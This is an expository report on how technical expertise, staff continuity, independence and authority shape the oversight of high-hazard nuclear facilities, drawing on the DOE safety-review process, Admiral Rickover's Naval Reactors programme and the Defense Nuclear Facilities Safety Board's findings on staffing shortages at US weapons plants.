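# Technical expertise and staff continuity in the oversight of high-hazard facilities

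## Who oversees a hazardous facility and what they have to judge

A high-hazard facility is one where a failure could kill many people or contaminate a wide area. Nuclear reactors are the usual example, and nuclear waste plants and offshore oil wells also qualify. The people who run such a facility rarely have final authority over how they run it. Managers, owners, safety offices and government regulators review their plans and inspect their work, and some of them can stop it. An overseer here is any person or body, inside or outside the chain of command, that reviews, approves or can halt the work.

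Overseers often know less about a plant than the people they oversee. Nuclear engineers and officials have argued for decades about how much this matters and whether the solution is to hire experienced engineers and keep them in their jobs for years. Governments and companies that supervise advanced AI systems now face a similar question.

### The layers

Operators are at the bottom of the chain of command. They handle the equipment and follow written procedures. At the American nuclear weapons plants, they work for an operating contractor, a company that runs the site for its owner, the US Department of Energy. *The DOE Technical Personnel Problem* (Crawford, 1996) traces the chain from the Secretary of Energy through assistant secretaries and field managers to the laboratories and contractors. This chain is called line management, and it is responsible for safety.

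Two more bodies check line management. One is the department's own safety office, which is not supposed to run the work. The other is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body that Congress established in 1988. The Board examines the plants and sends recommendations to the Secretary, but it has no authority to take over the department's job. John Crawford served on the Board and had earlier worked at the headquarters of the Navy's reactor programme, so he writes as a participant with a side in the argument.

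Other industries and countries divide the roles differently. An electricity company may own and operate a reactor under a licence from an outside regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States or the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain. In Britain, a public body called the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) is accountable for old nuclear sites, while separate companies hold the licences. The NDA (2011) acknowledged in its guidance that its duties "clearly overlap" with those of the licensed company, which keeps day-to-day control and the primary responsibility.

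### One change to one procedure

The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) gives the example of a plant that stores used reactor fuel in a pool of water. The plant's documented safety analysis (the approved study of what could go wrong and which controls keep the plant safe) describes moving the fuel only with a special handling machine. Suppose someone at the plant wants to move it another way.

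The contractor's own staff look at the idea first. They describe the change, review it technically, usually walk through the new procedure where the work will be done, and take it to their managers for approval. To approve it sensibly, they have to know the pool and the equipment well. For example, they need to know what happens if the new tool jams with fuel hanging from it, and whether an operator could reach it.

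An engineer then screens the change by asking whether it alters the facility or the procedures that the safety analysis describes, or amounts to a test that the analysis leaves out. This is mostly careful reading, and for the fuel pool the answer is plainly yes. Someone who took no part in preparing the change checks the result, but may work in the same organisation.

A yes at screening leads to a fuller determination with six questions. The first two are whether the change could make an accident in the existing analysis more probable or its consequences worse. The next two are the same questions about a malfunction of equipment important to safety. The last two are whether the change could create a type of accident that nobody has analysed or a new type of malfunction. If any answer is yes, the contractor must get the department's approval before making the change, under the federal regulation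 reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*. If all six answers are no, the contractor can approve the change itself, and the department receives an annual summary of such determinations.

Answering the questions takes technical knowledge as well as conscientiousness. The Department of Energy points out that rerouting a drinking-water pipe above the control centre for safety motors could create a new way for those motors to fail. For a chemical process line, reviewers have to consider whether a newly specified chemical introduces a new reaction. A good manager who knew no chemistry could read the whole procedure without noticing the problem.

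If any answer is yes, the file goes to the department. Its reviewers have to decide whether the contractor picked the right accidents to analyse and whether the controls still cover them, which takes much the same knowledge as doing the analysis. The department also keeps its own observers, called Facility Representatives, at the plants. The Department of Energy (1998) required candidates for the post to complete a general technical qualification standard and another specific to the job.

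The contractor's engineers decide which changes the department must approve, so if they wrongly decide that a dangerous change doesn't need approval, it can go ahead without the department's review. To reduce this risk, the department approves the contractor's screening procedure in advance and can review past determinations. The contractor has no such discretion over a new facility or a major modification, for which eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis* requires the department to approve the safety case before operation starts.

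The internal safety office instead has to judge whether the line did its job on the fuel pool. Crawford (1995), in *Principles and Practices of Safety Oversight*, told the department's internal overseers to report problems and leave the solutions to the line. An overseer who supplies a fix may later hesitate to report that it failed. He also warned them against watching work they did not understand. An inspector who hasn't learned a procedure's limits may not notice an operator breaking one, and the crew will take the inspector's silence as consent.

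The outside Board samples the work of everyone below it, and Crawford's 1996 paper describes a case in which the Board caught a procedure change. At the Pantex plant in Texas, workers take nuclear weapons apart using procedures based on those of the laboratories that know the weapons best. Crawford reports that plant staff were changing the procedures without sending the changes back for review by the laboratory, which knew better why each step was there. He objected to the missing review, whatever the merits of the changes.

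### What expertise and continuity are

Technical expertise means education and practical experience in the specific technology under review. Skill in management or law may be useful, but it does not count as technical expertise. Staff continuity means that the same qualified people, or trained successors with the records, stay with a facility long enough to know its history. An engineer new to the fuel pool may understand fuel handling well and still not know that staff insist on one machine because of a near miss fifteen years earlier.

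ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) treats staff continuity as the company's responsibility. Inspectors check whether any post relies on one person's knowledge, whether the company has succession and contingency plans, and whether people leaving key roles formally hand over their work. A company that borrows experts from its parent must show that they can't all return at once unless arrangements are in place to replace their knowledge.

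Independence, authority and a large staff are easy to mistake for expertise, but an overseer can have any of them without it. Independence depends on the reviewer's position relative to the organization under review. The contractor's second reviewer at the fuel pool may have plenty of expertise but very little independence. Authority is the power to enforce a judgment, which the Board largely lacks because its power is to recommend. A small staff does not excuse a lack of expertise, since ONR expects small licensees that rely heavily on suppliers to have a strong capability of their own to understand what they are buying. Crawford likewise complained that the Department of Energy had too few qualified people, without claiming that it had too few people overall.

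### The demanding customer

Drawing heavily on his years with the Navy's reactors, Crawford (1996) argued in *The Demanding Customer* that an owner should use its expertise to be a demanding customer. Such an owner has enough technical competence among its own employees to set requirements for a contractor and judge the contractor's answers. Outside consultants can help, but the owner needs competence to choose them and to know what to ask, and the decision is still the owner's.

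Most of the essay, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board printed as an appendix to Crawford's paper on personnel, is about how a competent customer can go wrong. His example is the design of a large, advanced facility. The contractor submits mediocre work. The customer's engineers see the flaws and suggest something better, and the contractor, anxious to please, adopts it. After a few rounds of this, the customer's engineers have in effect joined the contractor's design team. The contractor has no reason to improve, its senior managers never hear about the problem, and the customer can no longer review the design objectively because it is partly the customer's own work. Crawford wanted the customer to take poor work up the contractor's management until someone there fixed it. He thought a small staff could do this if it was good enough.

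He also claimed that a strong customer gets stronger people from the contractor, because good engineers are scarce and a company will send its best ones to clients who would notice the difference. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with experience rather than figures. In *The Demanding Customer and the Hollow Organization*, Crawford and Krahn (1998) later extended the argument to outsourcing in general. They held that a contract alone cannot ensure performance, and that close attention to technical detail need not be micromanagement, since small neglected problems add up to delay and rework.

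The British term for much the same idea is "intelligent customer". ONR defines it as the capability to understand where and when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and review and accept the result. ONR applies this definition to the company holding the licence, which must remain in control of its contractors' work, while Crawford had a government owner in mind.

Crawford and ONR differ on how much the customer must know. Crawford told the internal overseers in 1995 that nobody should presume to oversee people unless "at least equal in competence" to them. ONR requires only that a licensee know enough to question a contractor's safety analysis, understand its limitations and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. The licensee need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis itself. ONR's standard is easier to staff, and even Crawford conceded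 that a customer will seldom have every speciality in depth. Whether ONR's standard is enough depends on how often fatal errors occur in the detailed analysis.

### The information gap

Crawford argued that the more a contractor's competence exceeds the overseer's, the greater the contractor's "technical ascendancy," until officials can hardly negotiate a sound agreement on safety. They then have to take the contractor's word for what the hazards are and whether the controls are adequate.

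Suppose, for illustration, that a contractor's engineers wrongly approve one in twenty dangerous changes. A government reviewer who works through the problem independently and catches half of their mistakes reduces that to one in forty. A reviewer who can only check that the contractor's file is complete and well argued will catch almost none, because the mistake usually lies in something the contractor never thought of, so the rate stays close to one in twenty.

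A reviewer in that position who refused every doubtful change, whatever its actual hazard, would slow dangerous changes but also safe ones, some of which are improvements.

### Four positions

Crawford argues that overseers need their own experts. The owner remains responsible for safety whatever the contract says, so it must be able to tell good work from bad. He answers doubts that a government can recruit such people by pointing to the Navy's reactor programme. If he is right, the overseers of troubled projects should turn out to have had the power to intervene but not the expertise to see that they needed to.

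Many people in the laboratories and contractor companies thought that the experts belonged with the contractor and that close supervision stifled them. Crawford lists their objections that government direction dampens imagination and initiative, subjects able professionals to questioning by less able ones, and costs too much. They could also point to the weapons programme's overall safety record, though Crawford replied that secrecy had kept its accidents, including major fires, from proper public examination. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin complained of "excessive oversight" and micromanagement at the national laboratories. It identified the "root deficiency" as the department's lack of a sustained, high-quality technical review capability, which suggests that the supervision was clumsy because the department lacked technical expertise.

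A British review found that safety cases had become increasingly long, technical and complex, and recommended simpler ones that licensees can use, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The lawyers add that a safety case must still have enough technical detail to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

A third camp cares more about independence than expertise. Most people who understand reactors learned about them in the reactor industry, and they may share its outlook or hope to return to it. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, even without bribery. Crawford saw a smaller version among customers' field staff, who work alongside the contractor's people all day and drift towards the contractor's view. His remedy was to replace them. Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned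 from “Lessons Learned”* describes separating regulators from the promoters of a technology, and insulating them from political pressure, as a long-standing challenge for nuclear regulation. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had been both promoting and regulating nuclear technology.

Independence and continuity conflict. Rotation, the practice of moving officials between posts on a schedule, breaks up cosy relationships but also loses what the officials had learned about the plant. That loss can itself lead to regulatory capture, because officials who can't check the industry's claims have to rely on them. The dispute is therefore about whether experience makes inspectors friendlier to a company or harder for it to fool, which researchers can measure.

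The last position is that competent staff achieve little without authority. Crawford raised this doubt himself in 1995, when he told the internal overseers that they might wonder whether they had the power to bring about the changes they called for. He answered that Congress and the public will insist on action once fully informed. That is a lot to expect of whoever has to report the bad news to superiors, and in the same speech he complained that people with safety concerns too often lack the courage to do it. If authority is what counts, the record should include engineers who understood the danger, put it in writing and were still overruled.

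## The US Navy's reactor programme: oversight by long-serving engineers

John Crawford cited the programme he had come from, Naval Reactors, when people doubted that a government could hire and keep first-rate nuclear engineers. Naval Reactors is a joint organisation of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, and it is responsible for every reactor on an American warship, from design to disposal. It began in 1946, when a small group of naval officers under Captain Hyman Rickover went to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee to learn about nuclear power. Within seven years they had a prototype submarine reactor running on land, and the submarine Nautilus went to sea in 1955. Rickover stayed in charge until 1982.

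### Hiring and keeping the engineers

Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* describes in detail how the programme staffs itself. The Safety Board printed it in 1996 as an appendix to Crawford's paper on personnel. Krahn had worked at the programme's headquarters from 1979 to 1983, so he too was recommending a former employer.

The headquarters is small, with about 380 people for 103 reactors in 2003. By the programme's own count that year, about half were engineers, and the rest did clerical, administrative and financial work. Crawford wrote that all but a few of the staff were engineers or scientists, which doesn't match that count but does fit the people who make decisions. Every section head outside the finance group had technical training, and so did the public affairs officer.

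Krahn reports that candidates for headquarters had to come from the top tenth of their class at a reputable school. Three senior staff members from different divisions interviewed each one, mostly on technical matters. The interviewers had no fixed list of questions, and might ask a candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. The head of the programme then interviewed the candidate and made the decision.

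New engineers spent their first six months on an introductory course with homework and tests. After six to twelve months at headquarters they went to a reactor engineering school at Bettis, one of the programme's two laboratories, for a full graduate curriculum. The final project was to design a naval reactor core and show, among other things, that it would shut down safely with one control rod stuck out. The engineers then worked three weeks of shifts at an operating prototype and spent two weeks in a shipyard. The first tour lasted two to five years, and the programme treated it as a trial and did not keep people who still struggled after getting help.

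Keeping engineers was harder, because the Navy wanted its engineering officers to move between design, maintenance and procurement every three or four years. Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear post in that time. He won extensions for his officers, but these ruined their chances of promotion. Some resigned their commissions and stayed on as civilians, while others left. By the 1960s the headquarters had largely stopped hiring experienced people from outside and was training its own engineers. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told a House subcommittee that about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the programme for more than twenty years.

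A drawback of hiring only new graduates is that few staff have seen the work done any other way. Krahn doesn't discuss this. He presents the practice as workable once an organisation is technically strong enough to train its own successors, and he admits that the first round of hiring, when the screening was still poor, gave mixed results.

The programme also keeps an office at each laboratory, shipyard and major supplier. An experienced headquarters engineer leads each office after spending one or two years as an assistant at a field office and passing written and oral examinations there. The engineer eventually returns to headquarters, often to a senior job.

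Naval Reactors does rotate its people, which addresses Crawford's worry that field staff drift towards the contractor's view. But they stay within one technology and one organisation, and engineers can learn how a field office works as assistants before they run one. An official who moves from reactors to procurement policy, for example, brings none of this experience to the new job.

### One question, from laboratory to decision

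If engineers at Bettis want to use a material in untested conditions, the laboratory works out what data it lacks, designs a test and sends headquarters a written recommendation. The materials group and any other group with a stake in the answer, such as reactor engineering, review the recommendation. They usually send back a number of comments, which the laboratory has to resolve.

An engineer at headquarters then approves the test on the programme's behalf. Krahn calls this power "signature authority". The level required depends on the importance of the matter, and engineers earn the authority late, after senior staff have examined them on their assignments and on how their decisions affect the fleet. If the groups still disagree, they take the dispute, including the minority opinion, to the director. Once the test starts, the local field office follows it daily and headquarters engineers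 travel to watch.

If the result becomes a requirement, most later departures from it need written approval. Headquarters usually refuses requests for waivers. When a request makes sense, headquarters tends to conclude that it wrote the requirement too narrowly, and rewrites it.

Naval Reactors approves almost every detail of design and procedure, so a contractor has little opportunity to misjudge what to refer upwards, whereas at the Department of Energy's fuel pool the contractor's own staff decide whether the department needs to see a change at all. Naval Reactors officials said in 2003 that they avoided a bottleneck by dealing with urgent questions from the fleet first and letting others wait. That year they spent about 36 hours on a doubt about one circuit, restricted how crews could operate the plant, and then developed a permanent repair that would make the restriction unnecessary.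 According to Krahn, a ship in Guam could get an answer to a simpler question by telephone, and headquarters confirmed it in writing within 24 hours.

Crawford had warned that a customer's engineers who keep improving a contractor's work end up on its design team. A headquarters that sends back many comments on every proposal runs this risk. The programme tries to avoid it by requiring the laboratory to write the recommendation and resolve the comments itself, as if headquarters weren't there. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works when staff are busy. Rickover told Congress that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee of reactor experts also reviewed the safety of the ships, which gave him some check by people who had not taken part in the design.

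### Why Rickover wanted managers who knew the details

Rickover gave his 1979 testimony two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. He told the subcommittee that many people believed a management degree qualified someone to run any programme, whatever the technology, which he thought was about as sound as believing the world was flat. He said that he took good engineers and made them into managers.

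Rickover set out his reasons more fully that September in a magazine for federal managers. Yang reprints the article in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. Rickover began by arguing that technical projects fail in their details. He reasoned that subordinates pay attention to what the boss pays attention to, so the staff of a boss who thinks details are beneath him will soon ignore them. He dismissed management information systems and wanted key people to write to him regularly, in plain English, about what had gone wrong, what they were doing about it and what help they needed. Such letters are useful only to a reader who can judge the explanations in them.

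Rickover valued staff continuity for its effect on motivation as much as for the knowledge it preserved. He thought people should do a job as though they would hold it indefinitely, because a temporary custodian won't worry about what happens after the next promotion. Long service also gave an organisation a memory, but he did not rely on people alone for this. He insisted on written records, which let him look up why someone had made a decision years earlier.

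According to the testimony, people often pressed Rickover to cut the radiation shielding so that new ships could be smaller and lighter. He had worked out that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it 2 per cent lighter and raise the crew's radiation exposure tenfold, which made the decision easy. An official without the knowledge to work this out would have had only a vague unease about radiation to set against a designer's enthusiasm, and might well have lost the argument.

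Rickover's expertise also let him relax precautions. The first prototype had so many automatic safety interlocks that it could hardly stay running, so he decided to disable some. An overseer who couldn't tell which interlocks mattered would have had to keep them all or rely on someone else's judgement.

Admirers of the programme tend to treat technical competence as its key feature. Eggenberger (2007), writing for the Safety Board, called it the linchpin of safe hazardous operations. Rickover was more careful, telling Congress that "trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work". He described an admiral who was troubled by breakdowns in his conventionally powered ships and had asked for a copy of one Naval Reactors procedure. The procedure didn't help, because the admiral understood neither the problem nor how to solve it.

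### The safety record

Rickover testified that by May 1979 the Navy's nuclear ships had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year) and travelled over 40 million miles, with no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that significantly affected the environment. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026) gives the most recent figure, more than 179 million miles, with no reactor accident and no release that harmed people or the environment. Williams, a former submarine officer, runs the Department of Energy agency that supports the programme.

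A record of zero accidents puts an upper limit on the likely accident rate but can't show that the rate is zero. If the chance of an accident in any reactor-year is *p*, the chance of none in *N* reactor-years is about *e*^(−*pN*). With *N* = 1,800 and *p* = 1/600, that is about 5 per cent. So the record up to 1979 makes a rate above one accident in 600 reactor-years unlikely, but is consistent with any lower rate. Williams gives only the distance travelled, 179 million miles. If ships still travel about 22,000 miles per reactor-year, as the 1979 totals imply, that is roughly 8,000 reactor-years, and the upper limit falls to about one accident in 2,700 reactor-years.

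That record is excellent, but it doesn't sharply distinguish Naval Reactors from other ways of overseeing reactors. American commercial power stations, which were about as numerous as naval reactors in 2003, operate under licences from an outside regulator and have had no core meltdown since Three Mile Island. Naval reactors, though, have to withstand battle shock and much faster changes of power.

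The radiation doses are better evidence in one respect, because they vary and can therefore show improvement. Rickover reported that the total exposure of crews and shipyard workers in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled. Nobody in the programme had exceeded the federal limits since 1967.

The phrase "no reactor accident" also omits the loss of two American nuclear submarines, the Thresher and the Scorpion, which sank with all hands in the 1960s. The Navy set up a separate programme to certify the safety of submarines as ships, and NASA later took an interest in both that programme and Naval Reactors.

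### Krahn's proposal and NASA's comparison

Krahn wanted the rest of the Department of Energy to learn from Naval Reactors. He argued that both relied on contractors for most of the work and were responsible for nuclear safety, and complained of a widespread view that they were too different for this to be worth trying. The real difference was in the government's role. Naval Reactors gave its contractors "technical direction", which required engineers comparable to the contractors' best. The department practised "management oversight", and without such engineers it depended on the contractors' own proposals and could not easily see the weaknesses in them.

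He wanted the department to adopt the Navy's approach to selection, training and examination, and to make headquarters jobs attractive and prestigious enough that qualified people would stay. He did not propose copying every procedure. An office at a waste site doesn't need people who can advise a submarine captain by telephone. His paper shows that the two organisations were similar enough for the idea to be worth trying. It includes no example of another agency that tried it and little about where the money or political backing would come from, which is a large omission given how Rickover got his.

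NASA began its own exchange with the Navy in August 2002, before the Columbia accident drew attention to it. The first volume (NASA, 2002) dealt mainly with the submarine certification programme. The NASA team noted clear requirements with few waivers, a compliance office independent of the programme managers, and training that used the loss of the submarine Thresher. They suggested that NASA consider the same arrangement for checking compliance, and look at how the Navy had obtained a higher staff ceiling so that it could hire people in time to retain knowledge.

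The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The second volume, by NASA (2003), followed in July and covered Naval Reactors. The accident investigators found that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss as the physical causes, according to the House Science Committee's *NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges in the Wake of the Columbia Disaster* (2003). The committee invited the director of Naval Reactors, Admiral F. L. Bowman, to testify. Bowman (2003) described his programme's culture of safety in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, U.S. Navy*. In the text that SpaceRef published, he said he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA, but that the committee might draw useful conclusions. In December, NASA (2003) announced an agreement under which it and the Navy's Sea Systems Command would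 take part in each other's engineering investigations.

NASA already had plenty of engineers. It mostly admired the Navy's independent checking and firm central authority over requirements, so its comparison supports the case for expertise less directly than Krahn's does. The first volume also listed differences that limit how far NASA could adopt the Navy's practices. Submarines and spacecraft don't have the same chances to recover from a critical failure, and weight matters differently to each. Rickover could refuse to remove 100 tons of shielding, but a spacecraft designer has no such margin.

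### Other explanations for the record

Naval Reactors is a single programme, and it was unusual in nearly every respect. Its officials acknowledged in 2003 that its lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

Engineers in the US Navy's reactor programme have spent decades refining one kind of reactor, cooled by ordinary purified water, and Rickover applied what they learned from one plant to all the others. Engineers who stay for twenty years learn more when the technology stays the same. They might learn much less in that time at a site with a dozen unlike chemical processes.

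Funding and contract terms probably helped as well. Westinghouse had run the Bettis laboratory since the programme began, and Naval Reactors awarded most such work without competition, after hard negotiation. In 2003 the laboratories earned a fixed fee with no bonus for meeting dates, so they had little reason to cut corners. Rickover said he had several times stopped work and had equipment redesigned or rebuilt, accepting the cost and delay. An equally competent overseer would find that much harder if it had to fight for its budget every year and its contractor earned bonuses for meeting deadlines.

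Military discipline explains less of the programme's record than it seems to. Rickover described an admiral whose sailors were under the same discipline but whose ships' machinery still broke down, though the evidence for this is Rickover's own anecdote. At headquarters, most of the staff were civilians, the officers wore civilian clothes, and a junior officer who knew the subject could give orders to a senior one. On the ships, however, Rickover could require a year's training before a sailor joined a nuclear crew and remove anyone who used drugs, and few civilian employers have that much control.

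Secrecy limits the evidence on the programme's safety. Crawford's objection to the weapons plants' safety record also applies to his own former programme, because nearly all the figures come from the programme or its parent departments. The programme publishes annual reports, most recently Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026) in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, and Crawford says independent reviews supported its reputation. A serious release in a harbour near a city would also be hard to hide. Outsiders are much less likely to learn about near misses, which would be better evidence of how wide the safety margin is than a count of zero serious releases.

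Power is the hardest factor to set aside. Rickover told Congress that it had fully supported him for over thirty years, but that neither the Navy nor the Defense Department had supported him consistently. He also held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books of a biography by Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, he could have the Commission prod the Navy and then draft the Navy's reply. His engineers' judgments therefore took effect. Because expertise and authority always came together at Naval Reactors, its history can't show what either would have achieved alone. That would require cases where engineers understood the danger but lacked the power to act.

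Rickover's enemies in the Navy may also have contributed to the programme's safety, by giving him an incentive that few regulators have. In the foreword to the official history, Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s writes that any serious accident would have given the Navy its excuse to get rid of him, and that Rickover knew it.

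The programme shows that a government agency can recruit top graduates, train them to the level of its contractors' engineers and keep many of them for decades. Crawford was right about this, however much it contributed to the programme's safety record.

### The case against staying thirty-six years

According to the foreword, Rickover ruled naval nuclear power for thirty-six years. The foreword's writer had been, in his own word, a devotee, so his criticisms carry more weight than an opponent's would. He says that Rickover removed each possible successor as soon as one appeared, ignored his own failing powers and grew more unpredictable every year. Rickover led largely through fear. He controlled so much of the money that executives became servile to protect their companies' contracts.

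Rickover's interviews with candidates had also deteriorated. According to the foreword, they seldom touched on nuclear engineering, and the people he rejected were as good as those he accepted, since his staff had already screened them all. Williams, who admires him, repeats the story that Rickover shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also found that the interviews had become cursory and capricious as the number of trainees grew. This suggests that the selection system worked because of the preliminary technical interviews, and that Rickover's famous interviews added little.

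Other officers' objections went beyond Rickover's character. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, once the Navy's top officer, ranked him second only to the Soviet Union among the Navy's enemies. The Navy rotated officers partly for combat effectiveness, and the reviewer argued that fighting units need a mix of personalities and loyalties that a technical meritocracy doesn't supply. Rickover's attack submarines had also come to cost more than 600 million dollars each, and some officers wanted smaller nuclear boats or cheaper diesel-electric ones, which the United States had stopped building. An expert who holds a post for decades can come to decide which technology the country buys, as well as whether it is safe.

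Hyman Rickover reached the mandatory retirement age in 1962 but stayed on because successive presidents, under pressure from Congress, granted him a waiver every two years. He had cultivated members of Congress for years with letters from submarines at sea, and he named submarines after some of them. His last waiver lapsed on 31 January 1982.

President Reagan's Executive Order 12344, in the copy at the Reagan Library (1982), is dated the next day. It sets an eight-year term for the director and requires a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director may be a civilian or an active or retired naval officer, and the President must approve the appointment. One person heads the programme in both departments, as Rickover did. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director has direct access to the Secretary of Energy. The U.S. Code's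 *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force until Congress changes the law. Admiral W. J. Houston held the post in May 2026.

The director's eight-year term is at least twice as long as the usual Navy tour but less than a quarter as long as Rickover's tenure. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end the term early or extend it only if they both agree. The clause that allows extensions sets no limit on their length.

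## The US nuclear weapons plants and the shortage of qualified government staff

Naval Reactors and the plants that build, maintain and dismantle American nuclear weapons belong to the same department, but the department staffed them in nearly opposite ways. At the weapons plants, contractors employed most of the engineers, and the government officials overseeing them often had little training in the work.

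### How the department came to rely on its contractors

Crawford traced the shortage to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's forerunner. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, believed strongly in decentralisation. The Commission kept a very small headquarters and put large government offices at sites such as Oak Ridge and Savannah River. Laboratories and industrial contractors handled most technical questions, while the government offices managed contracts, budgets and administration. Those offices therefore had little reason to hire strong engineers, and the department inherited this arrangement along with the plants.

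Officials knew about the problem long before Crawford wrote. After Three Mile Island, the department studied its own reactors and reported in 1981 that headquarters and the field offices both had too few highly competent technical people. The study also recommended a similar review of the department's other nuclear work, which would presumably have covered the weapons plants, but the department never did one.

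In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of the reactors that made material for weapons. The study concluded that the Department of Energy had "relied almost entirely on its contractors" to identify safety concerns and recommend what to do about them. One reason was that the department lacked the technical ability and experience to take a full part in overseeing the reactors. The study predates the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), so the Board's later disputes with the department could not have influenced this finding. In December 1991 the Secretary of Energy told the President much the same thing about many of the department's managers and employees. The Board collected these judgments and several others at the end of its *Recommendation 93-3 to the Secretary of Energy* (1993).

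### A board that can recommend but not command

According to Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Congress created the Board because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. In a 1987 report on the legislation, senators wrote that they expected the Board to raise the department's technical expertise "substantially", as well as give safety advice. Congress left Naval Reactors out of the Board's remit because it thought that programme's safety record was outstanding.

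The Board is meant to have five members, all nuclear safety experts, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. They and their staff can investigate events, review designs and operations, hold hearings and require the department to report on a subject. Their main tool is the formal recommendation, which the Secretary must respond to but may reject. If the Secretary accepts, the department writes an implementation plan, and the Board can send back a plan that it finds inadequate. The Board can't fine anyone, order a change or shut a plant. In a March 2026 memorandum, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest, Sosson and another senior official described the Board as an advisory agency without enforcement powers. The Board contested much of the memorandum but did not dispute that description.

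A recommendation can take years to have any effect, even after the Secretary accepts it. In March 1990 the Board asked the department to identify the safety standards for its most important nuclear facilities, judge whether they were adequate and check how far the plants followed them. Crawford did not think this was technically hard. The department made five unsuccessful attempts at a plan and took more than four years to produce an acceptable one. The Board had to lend the department its own technical director and general counsel to get that far.

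### What the Board asked for in 1993

Recommendation 93-3, which the Board approved unanimously in June 1993, concerned the department's staff rather than its plants. The Board wanted the department to make attracting and keeping exceptional scientists and engineers a primary goal. It asked for a manager in the Secretary's office to coordinate recruitment and training, and for legal authority to fill key technical posts outside the ordinary civil service rules. It also suggested replacing departing staff with stronger people, borrowing nuclear-qualified officers whom the armed forces no longer needed, and inviting outside bodies to judge the results.

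The most important step was an inventory, in which the department was to write down the education and experience each key post required and compare them with those of the person in the job. Crawford called the difference the "delta". Without it, nobody could tell how large the shortage was, who needed training, and who could never be brought up to the standard.

The department began these comparisons in December 1995, the deadline for finishing them. Crawford doubted that they would be honest, because the supervisors making them had often chosen the people they were now assessing, and some supervisors' own technical ability was suspect. The qualification standards for technical managers and project managers, two of the posts where technical judgment mattered most, were among the weakest.

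### Counting the shortage

In 1994 the department hired 950 people into the organisations responsible for its defence nuclear work, a rare chance to improve. The Board's staff and outside experts compared the résumés and other documents of 445 of the new employees with the requirements of their posts. The results formed a bell curve centred on average ability. According to the staff, the department had picked highly qualified candidates no more often than it would have by chance. Most of the senior posts went to existing employees. The staff then looked at 470 people hired in the first nine months of 1995 and found them no better.

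Résumés are a crude guide to how well someone will judge a safety analysis, and the people who scored them worked for a body that was already pressing the department to hire better staff. Average recruits may also have been good enough for some posts. But the Board briefed the department on the results, and Crawford reports that nobody there had questioned the résumé analysis.

Crawford reports that the department's contractors employed more than 3,400 people to protect workers and the public from radiation. The department had 44 posts across ten major sites to oversee them, or about one for every 77 contractor staff. The American Board of Health Physics, which certifies specialists in the field, had certified four of the people in those posts. In a sample of the federal staff, about a third had no degree or a degree in a non-technical subject.

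Four of the 44 federal staff were certified, or 9 per cent, which was no lower than the proportion among contractors. Contractors averaged about ten certified specialists at each major site, or roughly 100 altogether. That was 3 per cent of their radiation staff, or about 8 per cent counting only the 1,300 managers and supervisors. The problem was that the four federal specialists covered only three sites, so the government offices at the other sites had no certified specialists.

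Contractors sometimes lacked expertise too, and an owner that relies on them for it may not find out. In October 1995 the manager of the department's office at Hanford, in Washington state, conceded that most radiation staff there, the contractor's as well as the department's, lacked the education and experience to do their jobs without professional support. At Savannah River, neither the department nor the contractor understood the chemistry of a waste process called In-Tank Precipitation.

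A draft study by the department's own weapons office linked the shortage to safety more directly than Crawford's counts did. The office reported in 1995 that some plants had operating limits that workers could not follow as written, and that plants often missed the required intervals for safety checks. It blamed both problems on a lack of talent in the field offices. The weapons office needed 30 to 40 more people, but the Secretary had authorised ten, and nearly a year after the first draft it had hired eleven.

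Frequent turnover at the top of the weapons programme added to the problem. By tradition a general or admiral ran the programme from inside the department. The first five stayed for an average of four years, but the Board dealt with four in its first six and a half years. The post had also dropped from two stars to one, and Crawford suspected that officers now took it largely because it counted as the "joint" duty they needed for promotion. A scheme that had sent 321 young officers to work at the weapons laboratories since 1953 ended in 1990, so fewer future programme heads would arrive knowing the subject. After two Board members complained in 1994, the Pentagon restored the second star and made a third year optional. The department depended on these officers but had not asked for either change.

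### Eight recruits at the Y-12 plant

Department officials told the Board that qualified nuclear engineers were hard to find and that weak employees were nearly impossible to remove. Crawford's best answer to the complaint about finding engineers was the example of Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In September 1994 the Board issued a recommendation about the plant's controls against accidental nuclear chain reactions. The Board also asked the department to assess the competence of its own office there as well as the contractor's staff.

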